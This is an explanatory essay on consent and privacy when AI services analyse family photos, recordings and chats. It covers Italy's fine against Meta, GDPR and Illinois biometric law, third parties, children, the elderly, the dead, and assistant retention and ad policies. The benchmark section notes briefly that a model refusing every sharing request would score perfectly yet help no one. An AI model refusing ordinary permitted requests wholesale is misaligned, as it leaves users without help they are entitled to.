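Since 2023, Facebook's Android app has had a feature called "Get suggestions from gallery when browsing Facebook". As people scroll, it shows them photos and videos from their phone that they might like to post. In July 2025 the Centro Tutela Consumatori Utenti (CTCU), a consumer centre in Bolzano, found this in the app's settings next to a newer option for ready-made edits, and reported it to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. In the CTCU's *Facebook accede a foto non pubblicate* (2025), director Gunde Bauhofer points out that every phone contains many pictures its owner doesn't want to share, such as photos of children. She calls it simply horrifying that a company would quietly give itself permission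 to process them.

The Garante investigated, carried out its own technical analysis and fined Meta €805 million (about $887 million). It announced the decision, *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2026* (number 10321455), a day later in a press release that the Italian news site imgpress reprinted in *Facebook* (2026).

The Garante objected to three things about the way Facebook obtained access:

- The app asked for the gallery once, with a single permission that covered the whole app and several features with different needs.
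- Before that request came a vague notice about enabling "other features", from which users couldn't tell that they were also agreeing to gallery suggestions.
- The suggestions were on by default.

Each of these corresponds to a condition of valid consent. A single permission for several features isn't specific, a vague notice doesn't inform anyone, and a setting that is on by default involves no clear action by the user. The authority added that full access lets the app read the user's entire photo archive, usually permanently, and that neither the user nor the authority can check which information the app uses.

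The legal basis was Article 122 of Italy's privacy code, which puts the ePrivacy rules into Italian law and protects a smartphone as part of a person's private sphere. Any access to the phone's contents requires free and informed consent, even if the software runs on the device, no data leaves it and nobody suffers harm.

#### Meta's defence

Meta first argued that Italy had no authority to decide the case. The Irish regulator usually leads on GDPR matters involving Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland, as Stan (2026) explains in *Italy fines Meta €805m over Facebook’s access to Android photos*. The Garante replied that it had acted under the ePrivacy rules, which do not assign a lead regulator.

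Meta had no immediate comment on the substance, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News published as *Meta fined $887M in Italy over Android gallery photos, videos on Facebook* (2026). It soon said that it would appeal and called the fine "disproportionate". A spokesperson, quoted in the Milwaukee Sun's *Meta to appeal Italy’s €805 million fine over user photos*, described "a simple feature that helps people share photos and videos". The spokesperson said that users have to grant permission on their device before it works and can change that permission at any time.

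Both sides may have the facts right. Users granted a permission, and the Garante doesn't deny it. The dispute is about whether permission for the whole app can serve as consent to one feature inside it. On the wording of the law, the Garante seems to have the stronger position, because someone who gave Facebook access to their gallery to post one holiday picture hadn't been asked about suggestions. Meta's complaint about the size of the fine is more persuasive, because the feature showed people their own photos and the press release doesn't describe any leak or any picture reaching another person.

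In setting the amount, the Garante considered the number of people involved (about 20 million Android users in Italy), how long the violation lasted, a 2019 decision against the company and what it called poor cooperation. It gave Meta some credit for changes made after the complaint, but said they came late and reached only people who updated the app. The total is about 0.47% of the group's worldwide turnover. Meta's largest GDPR fine, for data transfers, was €1.2 billion.

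Meta has 60 days to ask for separate consent for this feature and clearly explain what it does, what access it involves and how to turn it off. The feature must stay off by default, even for people who have already granted gallery access. If Meta misses the deadline, it can't activate the feature for anyone who hasn't given valid consent. It must also report its plans to the authority within 30 days and the measures it has taken within 90 days.

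The case did not examine whether Meta trains AI on gallery pictures, which the company denies. It also did not cover Meta's newer feature that processes gallery content in the cloud. The Garante reserved the right to look into that feature separately.

The decision's effect on other companies depends on what access they request and why. A memoir app that requests photos only to make a book, and says so on the same screen, faces little risk from it. An assistant that requests the whole camera roll, and later adds new features under the same permission, is in much the same position as Facebook.

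#### A proposal to change the rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. They would move the consent rule for reading personal data on a device from the ePrivacy rules into the GDPR. Cases like the Italian one would then probably go to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base, as Meta wanted. The amendments would also confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, subject to safeguards and a right to object. They would add a limited exception for special category data that remains in AI training material despite efforts to remove it.

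A leaked draft had gone further by limiting the stricter rules to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact. This limit would have undone much of the 2022 ruling, but the Commission left it out of the published version. The amendments can become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text. The Garante decided the Meta case in November 2026 under the existing ePrivacy rule.

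### Meta's cloud processing of unpublished photos

Meta's cloud feature, which the Garante left for later, goes further than the gallery suggestions for which it issued a fine. Gallery suggestions can work by reading photos on the phone, whereas the cloud feature sends unpublished photos to Meta's servers.

In June 2025, TechCrunch reported that some Facebook users were being asked to allow "cloud processing" when they created a Story, a post that disappears after a day. If they agreed, Meta would select pictures and videos from their camera roll, using details such as time, place and theme, and upload them to its cloud "on an ongoing basis". In return, users would get ideas such as collages, recaps and AI restylings. Meta promised that only the user would see the suggestions and that it wouldn't use the pictures to target advertisements. By accepting, users also agreed to Meta's AI terms,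 which allow the company to analyse images, including facial features.

This request was fairly informative compared with the permission in the Italian case. It described one feature, mentioned the upload and left the choice to the user. Even so, "ongoing basis" and "themes" are hard to picture. Meta explained on its help page that suggestions would mostly use photos from the last 30 days, but that those based on themes such as pets, weddings or graduations could include older ones. A user who expected Meta to look at last weekend's photos might not expect it to upload wedding photos from 2014.

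Meta's promise about AI training changed between the feature's test and its launch. During the test, Meta told The Verge that it was not using these unpublished photos to train its models, but didn't answer when asked whether it might do so in future. When it launched the feature in the United States and Canada in October 2025, it said it would not use camera roll media to improve its AI unless the user edited the media with Meta's AI tools or shared it.

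This still protects most of the camera roll, since people will ignore most suggestions. But the feature is meant to get people to edit and share their photos, so the exception applies whenever the feature works as intended. Meta can fairly reply that people who post a picture on Facebook have made a new choice about it, but they are choosing to show it to friends, and many who tap "Share" on a collage won't connect that with AI training.

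In 2026 Meta extended the feature to the EU and the UK, which brought it under the laws described above. If the European request resembles the American one, it avoids two of the faults in the Italian case, because Meta asks about the feature separately and leaves it off until the user agrees. The content of the photos is still a difficulty, because Meta has to choose them from a camera roll before anyone knows what is in it, and the uploaded set can easily include a prescription or a religious ceremony. Under the Court's 2023 ruling on mixed data, one such photo might require explicit consent for the whole set.

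Suppose Marta turns the feature on for her holiday pictures. The following spring, Facebook offers her a collage of her brother Tomas's fiftieth birthday, which she likes and posts for the family. The collage includes the picture showing the metformin box, and because she has shared it, Meta could use it to improve its AI under the terms of the American launch. She tapped twice, almost a year apart, and saw no mention of his health on either screen.

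## People in the photos and stories who never agreed

Marta accepted the service's terms once, for herself. The software then went through pictures of 120 people and ten hours of stories about her family. Her brother Tomas is now in its records, although he has never opened the app. Marta did nothing unusual, since nobody can photograph or describe their own life without including other people. Nearly a quarter of Priva-See's inferences concerned the user or someone close to them.

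### How one person's choice exposes another

Researchers call this problem interdependent privacy, meaning that one person's privacy depends on what other people share. The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz. A few hundred thousand people installed the quiz app, but it also collected data about their friends, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

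In *IDP-Bench* (2026), Hussain, Vincent and colleagues describe two ways that data shared by one person can reveal information about others. Some data is about several people, such as a group photo or a contact list. Other data is about one person but reveals something about another because the two are related or alike. For example, type 2 diabetes runs in families, so a note that Tomas has it also suggests a higher risk for his relatives Marta and her daughter.

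#### Conflicts over group photos

The closest large study of ordinary photo sharing predates AI assistants. For *Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (2017), Such, Porter and colleagues surveyed 1,033 Americans about the last time a shared photo had caused a disagreement. About half had posted the photo, and the others were unhappy about a photo of them that someone else had posted. Of the second group, 96% said nobody had asked them first.

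That figure covers only photos that led to a conflict, so it exaggerates how rarely people ask. The conflicts were mostly minor and mostly involved friends and family, and participants were more often happy than unhappy about pictures others shared of them. But 53% of the unhappy people never complained, and a third of those kept quiet because they didn't want to upset anyone. People who had posted a photo considered 86% of the conflicts resolved, while people unhappy about a photo considered only 54% resolved.

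Marta could easily make the same mistake of taking Tomas's silence for agreement. Someone who dislikes a photo on Facebook can see it and ask the poster to take it down, and asking settled the matter in all 338 cases where someone did. Tomas can't see what the AI service has written about him, so he can't object until somebody tells him.

#### What people tell chatbots about others

People also talk to chatbots about their families and friends. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues examined conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and found identifiable details about users and other people. One user said their parents were getting divorced, and another asked for advice about a girlfriend's video. These users had agreed to let researchers publish their conversations, but the parents and the girlfriend had not. The researchers didn't count how often this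 happened, and many of the names their software detected came from fiction.

Some users apply their own rules. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), an interview study of AI companions, quotes one participant who discussed "what may be going on in my family or friends' lives", while another wouldn't tell the companion anything about someone that the participant would be upset to have said to that person's face. A participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) replaces names with "person A and person B". But another participant in that study wanted the chatbot to keep a persistent description of the person he was discussing, to get better advice.

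A few people object to the whole practice. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a survey about chatbots and personal advice, quotes one respondent who felt that asking about intimacy with a partner would be "invading the other person's consent". Three others said they would have serious doubts about a relationship if their partner had used AI for advice about it. These are individual responses from small studies, so we can't tell from them how common the worry is.

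#### Whether the model could notice

An assistant could in principle detect when a request affects someone else. Hussain, Vincent and colleagues tested eight models on this with 97 invented situations, such as sharing a group photo or meeting notes. Six models correctly identified that the data belonged to several people more than 90% of the time. However, seven of the eight scored below 74% at naming who else the data affected, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate.

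The high scores are less impressive than they look because the right answer was always yes to the ownership question and always no to the sharing question. A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on sharing and been useless to Marta. The models were also old, open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. A current model would probably do better at listing the people in a story, but its output still couldn't account for the fact that Tomas hasn't told their mother he is ill unless Marta mentioned it.

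### What the GDPR requires

Marta herself probably has no duties under the GDPR. The law exempts people who handle personal data for a "purely personal or household activity", so people don't need a privacy notice to keep an address book or a family album.

The EU's Court of Justice reads this household exemption narrowly. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, made web pages about herself and 18 colleagues. She mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time. In 2003 the Court held that the exemption didn't cover her, because anyone on the internet could read the pages. It also held that her mention of the foot injury counted as health data.

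František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a fixed camera under his eaves after repeated attacks on his house. It also filmed the street and the entrance to the house opposite. In 2014 the Court held that the filming wasn't a purely household activity either, because the camera pointed outwards from his private space. It added that protecting his family and property could be a legitimate reason for filming, so the camera wasn't illegal just because it fell outside the exemption.

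These cases suggest that Marta is safe if she prints a few copies of her book for relatives, and much less safe if she puts it online. Social media with a limited audience is harder to classify. In 2020 a Dutch court ordered a grandmother to remove pictures of her grandchildren from Facebook and Pinterest after their mother objected. The court couldn't establish that the exemption applied, partly because it didn't know how she had restricted access to her account. Using an AI service is different again, because Marta gives the pictures to a company that will analyse them but doesn't publish anything herself.

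#### The company's duties

The exemption doesn't cover the company. Under the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to businesses that provide the means for household activities. The company therefore needs a legal ground for using Tomas's data. Marta's contract can't provide one because Tomas isn't a party to it, and he hasn't consented. The remaining ground is legitimate interests, which requires weighing the company's and Marta's interest in the book against Tomas's interest in being left out.

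His illness is a bigger problem, because Marta can't give explicit consent for her brother's health data. On a strict reading, the company has no right to infer his diabetes, or even to index the recording in which she mentions that he is ill.

A company could fairly object that this reading would also cause problems for every email provider, because people often write to each other about sick relatives. This is why few people apply the rule so literally to plain storage. But an email provider can deliver a message without working out who in it is ill. A service that labels Tomas's illness and files it under his name is using the information in a way that storage does not require.

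In December 2025 the Court ruled on a case in which someone had posted a fake advertisement on an online marketplace, offering a woman's sexual services and showing her photos and phone number. It held that the marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has their explicit consent. Those advertisements were public, so the ruling doesn't settle what a company must do with a private album. Applying it there would also be awkward, because the company would have to inspect every photo, including those it shouldn't, to tell which are which.

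#### What Tomas can do

A company that gets someone's data from another person normally has to inform the person it describes within a month. The company is exempt if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect the person in other ways, such as by publishing the information it would have given them. A service that knows Tomas only as a face and a first name can reasonably argue that it is exempt. In practice, his notice is likely to be a paragraph in a privacy policy that he has no reason to read.

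Tomas can also ask the company what it holds about him, have mistakes corrected, and object to processing based on legitimate interests, which the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. But first he has to know that Marta uses this service, and then show which Tomas in its records he is. Asking his sister directly would be much easier, because the company might ask for a photo to match against its face groups, and he would then have to give it another picture of himself to find out what it had learned from the old ones. It may also withhold material that would expose Marta's private life.

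### Face grouping in Illinois

Illinois has a stronger law on face scans. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to notify people in writing and get their written agreement before it collects a scan of their face geometry. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

Lindabeth Rivera, who had no Google Photos account, sued Google in 2016 under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. An acquaintance had taken about 11 pictures of her on an Android phone, which uploaded them to Google Photos, and the software measured her face to group them. Google argued that the Act excludes photographs and information derived from them. In 2017 a federal judge let the case continue, reasoning that a template of facial measurements could count as a scan of face geometry under the Act even if it was made from a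 photo.

The same judge dismissed the case in late 2018. Google hadn't shared the templates outside the company, and he found no concrete injury of the kind federal courts require. The plaintiffs moved to a state court, which doesn't apply that requirement, and in 2022 Google agreed to pay $100 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered Illinois residents who had appeared in a picture in Google Photos since May 2015, whether or not they had an account. This was one of the few times people have received money for appearing in somebody else's photos, but the settlement left open whether face grouping had broken the law.

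A later ruling made such claims harder to win. Clayton Zellmer didn't use Facebook, but his friends uploaded pictures of him, and Facebook's software turned his face into a string of numbers to check whether it matched any user. In June 2024 a federal appeals court agreed with him that the Act can protect people who don't use a service. He still lost, because Meta's evidence showed that nobody could use those numbers to identify him.

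In Marta's case, though, the service keeps Tomas's face group and she has typed his name under it, so a court might well decide that the group's measurements do identify him. Other states can also bring claims. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle several privacy claims, including one over face data from Google Photos, again without admitting wrongdoing. But these laws cover only biometrics, so they would give Tomas no claim over a caption that mentioned metformin.

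### Children

Parents normally decide for young children, so Marta can agree on behalf of her daughter Ana, but she has no authority over the other children in the sports-day photos. Much of the law on children's data also assumes that the child is using the service. The GDPR's rule on the age of digital consent, which countries set between 13 and 16, applies to services offered directly to a child. The main American law on children's privacy online covers information that companies collect from children under 13, but not what parents tell a company about them.

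The dispute over Dazzle in October 2026 concerned this kind of use. Dazzle's founder, Marissa Mayer, told The New York Times that a teacher had asked her for three bullet points about what made her ten-year-old daughter special. Mayer put the question to Dazzle, which searched her camera roll and described the girl as "empathetic, creative and an animal lover" (Constantin, 2026, *Marissa Mayer defends using her Dazzle AI to describe her daughter*).

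Most of the critics thought a mother should answer such a question herself. *Outsourcing parenting to AI?* (The Week, 2026) quotes commenters who called the story "bleak", and Amanda Silberling of TechCrunch, who wrote that "our relationships with other people are not a tech product".

Mayer replied on X that she hadn't been overwhelmed by the task. She found it "laughably limiting" to sum up a child in a few bullets, and her team had just got an early prototype working. She pasted in the teacher's email expecting Dazzle to fail, because her daughter has an identical twin. Dazzle told the girls apart and found kindergarten projects that Mayer had forgotten, which she combined with her own ideas. She told Hinchliffe that this was a test, not a use Dazzle suggests to customers, and that she was trying to give parents time.

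This answers the charge of lazy parenting well. A parent who remembers an old school project because software found the picture has gained something, and the daughter may enjoy it too. But the argument was about what the mother should do, and hardly addressed whether the girl would want software to analyse years of pictures of her. Her twin sister was also involved, since the software had to learn to tell the twins apart to describe one of them.

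The word "empathetic" is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the same process could produce "anxious" or "behind in reading", and a child of ten can't easily contest a description she hasn't seen. By the time she is old enough to agree or refuse, the record may go back to her birth. A ten-year-old can still give a useful opinion, and since 2024 French law has required parents to protect their child's right to their own image jointly and to involve the child according to age and maturity. A judge can forbid one parent to share pictures without the other's agreement. But the law is about publishing pictures, and Marta could let a private service analyse Ana's without sharing them with anyone else.

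### Older adults who depend on others

An adult with dementia may have agreed to something years ago, and may agree today but forget by tomorrow. In England and Wales, the law presumes that adults can decide for themselves and treats each decision separately. Someone who can't manage their savings may still be able to say whether they want to talk about a wedding photo. A daughter or son has no automatic power to decide for them, and anyone who does decide must act in the person's best interests.

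In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026), Li, Chan and colleagues studied what happens when software describes an older person to a relative. They first interviewed 12 relatives and two older adults, who saw almost nothing objectionable in sample summaries of another person's day. One of the older adults called herself "an open book". The researchers suspected that samples wouldn't reveal people's real concerns, so they ran the system for three months with an 81-year-old woman and her son.

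She wore a smartwatch and had 33 sensors in her flat. Each morning a language model summarised her previous day, and she had about an hour to remove sentences or stop the summary. If she did nothing, the summary went to her son. Before the trial she was happy to share everything, but once it began she disliked reading that she had "remained mostly sedentary". The description matched the sensor data, but it made her sound housebound when she had been out walking her dog. She worried about how her son would see her.

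Over the 90 days of summaries, she removed ten sentences, all on three of those days. She may have been content with the rest, and both she and her son wanted to keep the service afterwards. A weakness of the study's default was that a summary she hadn't opened in time would still have gone to her son. During one period her notifications went to a spam folder, and the share of days on which she logged in fell to 79%.

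The study involved one healthy, independent woman who got on well with her son, and the system used sensors, not photos. The researchers chose her partly because they expected few problems. Someone with dementia would be less likely to open the email or spot a misleading sentence, so treating silence as agreement would give them almost no protection. A memoir app or a care home could ask for consent again at each session and stop if the person seemed upset, which dementia researchers already do and call process consent. This takes more staff time than a single form, but it doesn't depend on a person remembering what they signed.

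### The dead

Suppose Marta uploads her late father's letters and 200 pictures of him. The GDPR protects only living people and lets each country set its own rules for the dead, so whose consent counts depends heavily on where the family lives.

| Place | Rule on a dead person's data |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Data protection law covers only the living |
| Denmark | Data protection rules continue for ten years after death |
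| France | People can leave instructions about their data; without any, heirs have limited rights, for example to settle the estate |
| Italy | People with an interest of their own, or with family reasons that deserve protection, can use the dead person's rights, unless that person validly ruled it out |
| China | Close relatives can see, copy, correct or delete the data for their own legitimate reasons, unless the dead person arranged otherwise |
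| California | Heirs control commercial use of a name, voice or likeness for 70 years, if it had commercial value at death |

The California rule would not help a baker. The Italian rule could give both Marta and Tomas a claim, but if she wants a chapter on their father's drinking and he wants it left out, neither has an obviously better right to speak for their father. The best evidence of their father's wishes is what he said or did. He more or less gave permission if he told the story at every Christmas dinner, but not if he hid the bottles.

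Facts about dead people can also reveal private information about their living relatives. In 2007, EU regulators gave the example of a dead woman known to have had haemophilia. Because of how the disease is inherited, this can reveal that her son has it too, so the information counts as personal data about him. A note that Marta's father had diabetes would be weaker evidence about Tomas, but a model could combine it with the evidence of the metformin box.

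### Who may tell the story

Memoirists have argued about other people's privacy for much longer than AI companies have. *Vulnerable Subjects* (2004), by the American literary scholar G. Thomas Couser, examines how relatives, friends and carers write about people who can't answer in writing or give meaningful consent. Couser borrows principles from medical ethics, such as respecting people's choices and avoiding harm, and argues that the writer's responsibility grows with the closeness of the relationship and the other person's dependence. He discusses *The Broken Cord*, in which Michael Dorris described his adopted son's disability. The book drew attention to the damage that alcohol can do in pregnancy, but the son was poorly placed to judge how his father portrayed him.

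By Couser's standard, Ana and a relative with dementia need the most protection. Tomas is a competent adult, so Marta can ask him. She has a particular reason to ask, because he told her about the illness before he told his wife. Their mother still doesn't know, and she will find out from the family book if Marta prints it there.

#### Consent from everyone

The strictest rule would let a service analyse only people who have agreed. This would protect Tomas completely, but Marta would have to contact 120 people, including the child at the edge of the sports-day photo. She doesn't know who the child is, and the obvious way to find out is the kind of face search the rule is meant to prevent. Blurring the child would be simpler, but it wouldn't help with the stories.

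Requiring everyone's consent also gives everyone a veto, including people who behaved badly. The pianist James Rhodes wrote a memoir about the sexual abuse he suffered as a child. His former wife tried to stop its publication, arguing that reading it would harm their son. The UK Supreme Court allowed publication in 2015 and put great weight on his right to tell his own story. If a memoir needed the permission of everyone in it, an abuser could block one like his.

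#### The author's right

The view at the other end, that people own what happened to them and may tell it as they like, has a lot of merit. Marta's worry about her brother, for example, is part of her own life, and a memoir of that year that left it out would be false.

But being present doesn't make every fact part of one's own story. Niema Ash wrote a book about her friendship with the Canadian singer Loreena McKennitt and argued that she was describing her own experiences. In 2006 the English Court of Appeal upheld an order against parts of it, because much of the material was really about McKennitt, who had confided in her as a friend. Similarly, Marta can describe how she felt when Tomas told her about his diagnosis, but its date and the name of his drug are mostly his to share.

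#### Consent for sensitive or identifying uses

As a compromise, the service could handle ordinary pictures freely and require a person's consent only to identify them or record something sensitive about them. Tomas could then stay in the birthday picture, described only as a man with a cake, but the service would need his permission to label the group of photos showing his face with his name or to note his illness.

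Software has to read the medicine box to discover that it is sensitive, and models often miss sensitive details that depend on context. A service could avoid part of this problem by captioning the main subject of the picture, ignoring labels on shelves, and waiting until Marta types Tomas's name to ask her whether he knows. Some users would lie or tap through the question, as they do with permission requests, but asking would still protect him better than not asking. Marta would also need to have only one conversation, with her brother, instead of 120 with everybody she has photographed.

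#### What the software adds

One could reply that albums and memoirs have always exposed relatives, often to far more people. If the harm is other people finding out, a published memoir is usually worse than the service's notes, because it can reach Tomas's employer and neighbours, while the notes may never reach anyone but Marta.

The software changes how much gets written down and who chooses it. A memoirist picks the scenes and can cut a paragraph if someone in it objects. An AI service records everything in the photo, including the shelf Marta never noticed behind the cake.

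ChatGPT's memory feature saves facts about users for later conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% contained personal health information. More than 95% of the memory entries followed a message in which the user hadn't asked the chatbot to remember anything. The system also tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses.

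The researchers' method can't establish their claim that these entries were saved without consent. They searched the messages for phrases such as "remember this", but some users may have known that the feature was on and liked it. They also didn't count entries about other people. But their result fits what could happen to Marta's words "just after he got ill". She was describing one spring, and the system could turn that into a permanent entry that Tomas has a chronic disease.

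The author's right therefore justifies Marta's recordings much better than it justifies the service's file on Tomas. She chose to talk about his illness and can answer for that, but she didn't choose to have the service record his medication, compare it with the date of his birthday and store a probable diagnosis under his name. A service could write her chapter from the recording without keeping any of that, although she could then no longer search for everything about him. If Tomas asks her to leave the illness out, she can delete the sentence from the book, but she can remove the diagnosis only if the service lets her see it.

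## How long the material is kept, what it is reused for, and whether it can be deleted

Suppose Tomas hears about the family book and asks Marta to delete the photo from his fiftieth birthday. She deletes it from her phone and the service the same evening. By then the company may hold several other copies of the photo, or notes about it, and Marta can't remove all of them herself.

### The copies one upload can leave

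If Marta had also put the photo into a chat with an AI assistant and asked for a caption, the eight items in the table could exist afterwards. Not every company keeps all of them.

| Copy | What it might contain | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The photo in her library | Marta deletes it and the bin empties, which takes 60 days in Google Photos |
| Chat log | The photo again, her request and the answer | She deletes the chat, or an automatic time limit runs out |
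| Derived record | Caption, embeddings, face measurements, a guess about diabetes | The company erases it, ideally when the photo goes |
| Assistant memory | "Has a brother, Tomas, who is ill" | She deletes the entry, often separately from the chat |
| Backup | Any of the above, as it stood on a given night | The company overwrites its old backups |
| Safety log | Chats that an automatic filter flagged | A period that the company sets |
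| Reviewed sample | Chats that a person checked for quality | A period that the company sets |
| Training set | Text or images the company chose for training | The company drops them from future training, but finished models keep what they learned |

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this material. Without backups, a disk failure could destroy Marta's ten hours of recordings, and a company that erased flagged chats at once couldn't investigate serious misuse. On its general retention page, Google allows about two months to remove deleted data from its active systems and up to six months to remove it from encrypted backups. A company that restores an old backup also has to repeat every deletion its users have made since, or deleted material such as the birthday photo will reappear.

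### Four companies' terms

The next table compares the terms for four consumer assistants. The Google column is based on the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) dated 29 June and the accompanying questions and answers dated 10 August. Google revised the notice again in October. The other columns describe the policies and help pages that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had in force at the end of 2025, which may have changed since.

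| | Google (Gemini) | Meta (Meta AI) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default retention | 18 months; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | As long as Meta needs the data; no fixed period | Until the user deletes the chat | Until the user deletes the chat; up to five years for training copies |
| Training | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | On; people in the EU and UK can object, but US users have no general switch | On; a setting stops it for new chats | The user chooses; the 2025 prompt had the switch already on |
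| Uploaded images | Saved with the chat and open to the same uses | Meta can train on images shared with the assistant | Same treatment as the chat | Same treatment as the chat |
| Deleting a chat | Removes it, except for chats that reviewers have seen, which stay for up to three years | Can take 90 days, and another 90 for backups | Removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons | Removes it within 30 days and from future training; flagged chats can stay for two years |
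| Deleting a memory | Saved information has its own settings | The user deletes remembered details separately | Deleting the chat leaves the saved memory, so the user has to delete both | The user can edit or reset the memory separately |

By default, Google eventually deletes old chats, whereas ChatGPT and Claude keep them until the user acts. Google's default is therefore better for people who never look at their settings, including Marta if she forgot about the birthday chat. She might be worse off with Google if she deleted the chat, because a reviewer could already have seen it. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account, but the text would still describe a brother called Tomas who fell ill at fifty.

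Turning off Keep Activity cuts retention to 72 hours and stops Google from training its models on future chats. But users could easily trigger an exception by accident if they send feedback. Google then collects the last 24 hours of their chats, along with any uploads and material from connected apps, and keeps any reviewed material for up to three years. If Marta pressed the thumbs-down button because Gemini wrongly guessed that Tomas has diabetes, she would send both the guess and the photo to Google's reviewers.

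Anthropic's five-year retention period is the longest in the table for ordinary chats. In 2025, it replaced a 30-day limit for users who allow training. The company argued that a model can take 18 to 24 months to develop and that consistent data over several years improves its models and its detection of misuse. This explains why Anthropic wants to keep the chats for years, but it's less convincing as a reason for setting the switch to "on" before asking users.

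### How Google's advertising promise changed

A company can start using data for a new purpose without changing how long it keeps the data. For years, Google promised users of Drive, Gmail and Photos in its privacy policy: "We don't show you personalized ads based on your content." On 16 October 2026, Google added an exception. Ghedin (2026), in *Blink and you missed it*, sets the old and new sentences side by side. The promise no longer applies if "you choose to make data from these services available" to other Google products that "support personalized ads". Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*, was the first to report the change, a week after it took effect.

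By default, Google still doesn't use Photos content for targeted ads. The exception mainly concerns people who have connected Photos or Gmail to Google Search. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* introduced this connection as an opt-in for paying subscribers. With it, AI Mode, Google's conversational search, could use a hotel booking and old holiday pictures to suggest things to do on a trip. Under the new policy, Search can also use information obtained this way to choose ads.

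Google responded to the criticism in a statement to the news site Ars Technica, according to *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), an analysis by a Taiwanese community site. Google stressed that connecting the apps is optional and said ads would continue to reflect the user's query, the response and the user's interests, but would not be based directly on the inbox or photo library. Advertisers get no access to either. Google also rules out personalised ads based on sensitive categories such as health, religion and sexual orientation.

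Google promises not to pick ads "directly" from Marta's photos, which leaves it free to pick them from notes about her photos. It says on its help page that Search may refer to summaries, excerpts and inferences from the connected apps, and that the "same info may be used to show you ads". The health exclusion should keep "brother has diabetes" out of her ads. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers "buys sugar-free cakes", which a model could infer from the same pictures and an advertiser might treat as a taste in food.

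According to Google's help page for connected apps, Search doesn't train generative models directly on the images or audio in a Photos library. It does train them on the summaries, excerpts and inferences it produces while answering questions, after taking steps to reduce the personal information in them. Google advises people not to connect apps that hold confidential information they wouldn't want it to train on, which, if followed strictly, would rule out connecting almost any family album.

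People who connected Photos in the spring did so while the old promise was still in the policy. Google did give some warning. In March, it described the experience as free of ads for now and said it expected to show ads to connected users later (TechSpot, *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole*, 2026). Even so, Google now treats a choice people made to get better answers as a choice about advertising too. Shah suspects that most people would have refused if Google had asked them (*Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, 2026). That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it.

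Users can disconnect Photos from Search. When Shah did this, Google warned that it could still use the data it had already collected, including for ads. That data is stored in a separate Search Services History, and Google can also keep using it for training until the user finds and deletes it there. Deleting the original photo doesn't remove it.

Google says on its Gemini privacy page that it does not use the app's chats for advertising, and it promises to "clearly communicate" any change. Ghedin suggests that sharing a photo with the Gemini app has the same effect as connecting it to Search, which goes further than these published terms. If Marta asked the same question about her photos in both products, Google could use the answer for ads only if it came from Search.

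Meta allows less choice. Since 16 December 2025, it has used people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise their ads and the posts they see, and people can opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from this change, and said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as health or religion for ads.

Under the GDPR, a company that collects data for one purpose can't simply use it for an incompatible one. If it relied on consent for the first purpose, it needs fresh consent for the second. Otherwise it has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, what people would expect, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences and any safeguards. Finding a restaurant near Marta's hotel has little to do with targeting ads at her, so a company would struggle to justify the switch without asking her again.

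### What people know about assistant memory

Delete buttons are of little use to people who don't know that an assistant remembers them. For *Ghost of the past*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 people in China, 39 of whom had used ChatGPT. Only five understood how an assistant's long-term memory works. Even some frequent users thought it covered only a single conversation or that the assistant might share it with other users. Thirty hadn't noticed the notification that appears when the assistant saves something, and nobody had spotted private information in the list of saved memories without being prompted.

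Once the subject came up, 37 of the 40 participants could see that someone might infer private facts by combining several entries. The participants were 22.6 years old on average, and the researchers recruited them around one campus, partly through acquaintances, so the figures don't describe users in general. Memory was also a new feature at the time, and more people have probably noticed it since.

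The same researchers built a browser add-on, MemoAnalyzer, that shows users what a model could infer about them after each exchange. Red marks the most sensitive facts, and a stronger shade means the model is more confident. Clicking on a fact shows the earlier messages behind it, so the user can change or delete those too. In a five-day test with 36 people, participants preferred it to ChatGPT's normal controls and to managing memories by hand, and using it took about as long. It would help Marta if it picked out the right messages, but models' explanations of what led them to an inference are often unreliable.

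Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 users and again found varied and often incomplete ideas of how memory works. People also can't tell what is stored by recalling what they asked the assistant to save, because ChatGPT adds most memory entries without a request, as Zaman and Hoque found.

### Why deletion is hard

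#### Facts that outlive their source

A service that links its notes to their sources, as some of the research systems do, could erase the notes that came only from the birthday photo. The model would have to regenerate the event summary for Tomas's birthday without the photo.

This works as long as the links remain intact. They usually break when the assistant uses a fact in an answer, because the answer is saved in the chat log as ordinary text. If the memory feature then saves "Marta's brother has diabetes" from that chat, it records the chat as the source, with no link to the photo of a box on a kitchen shelf. Similarly, the summaries in Google's separate Search history remain after the photo is deleted.

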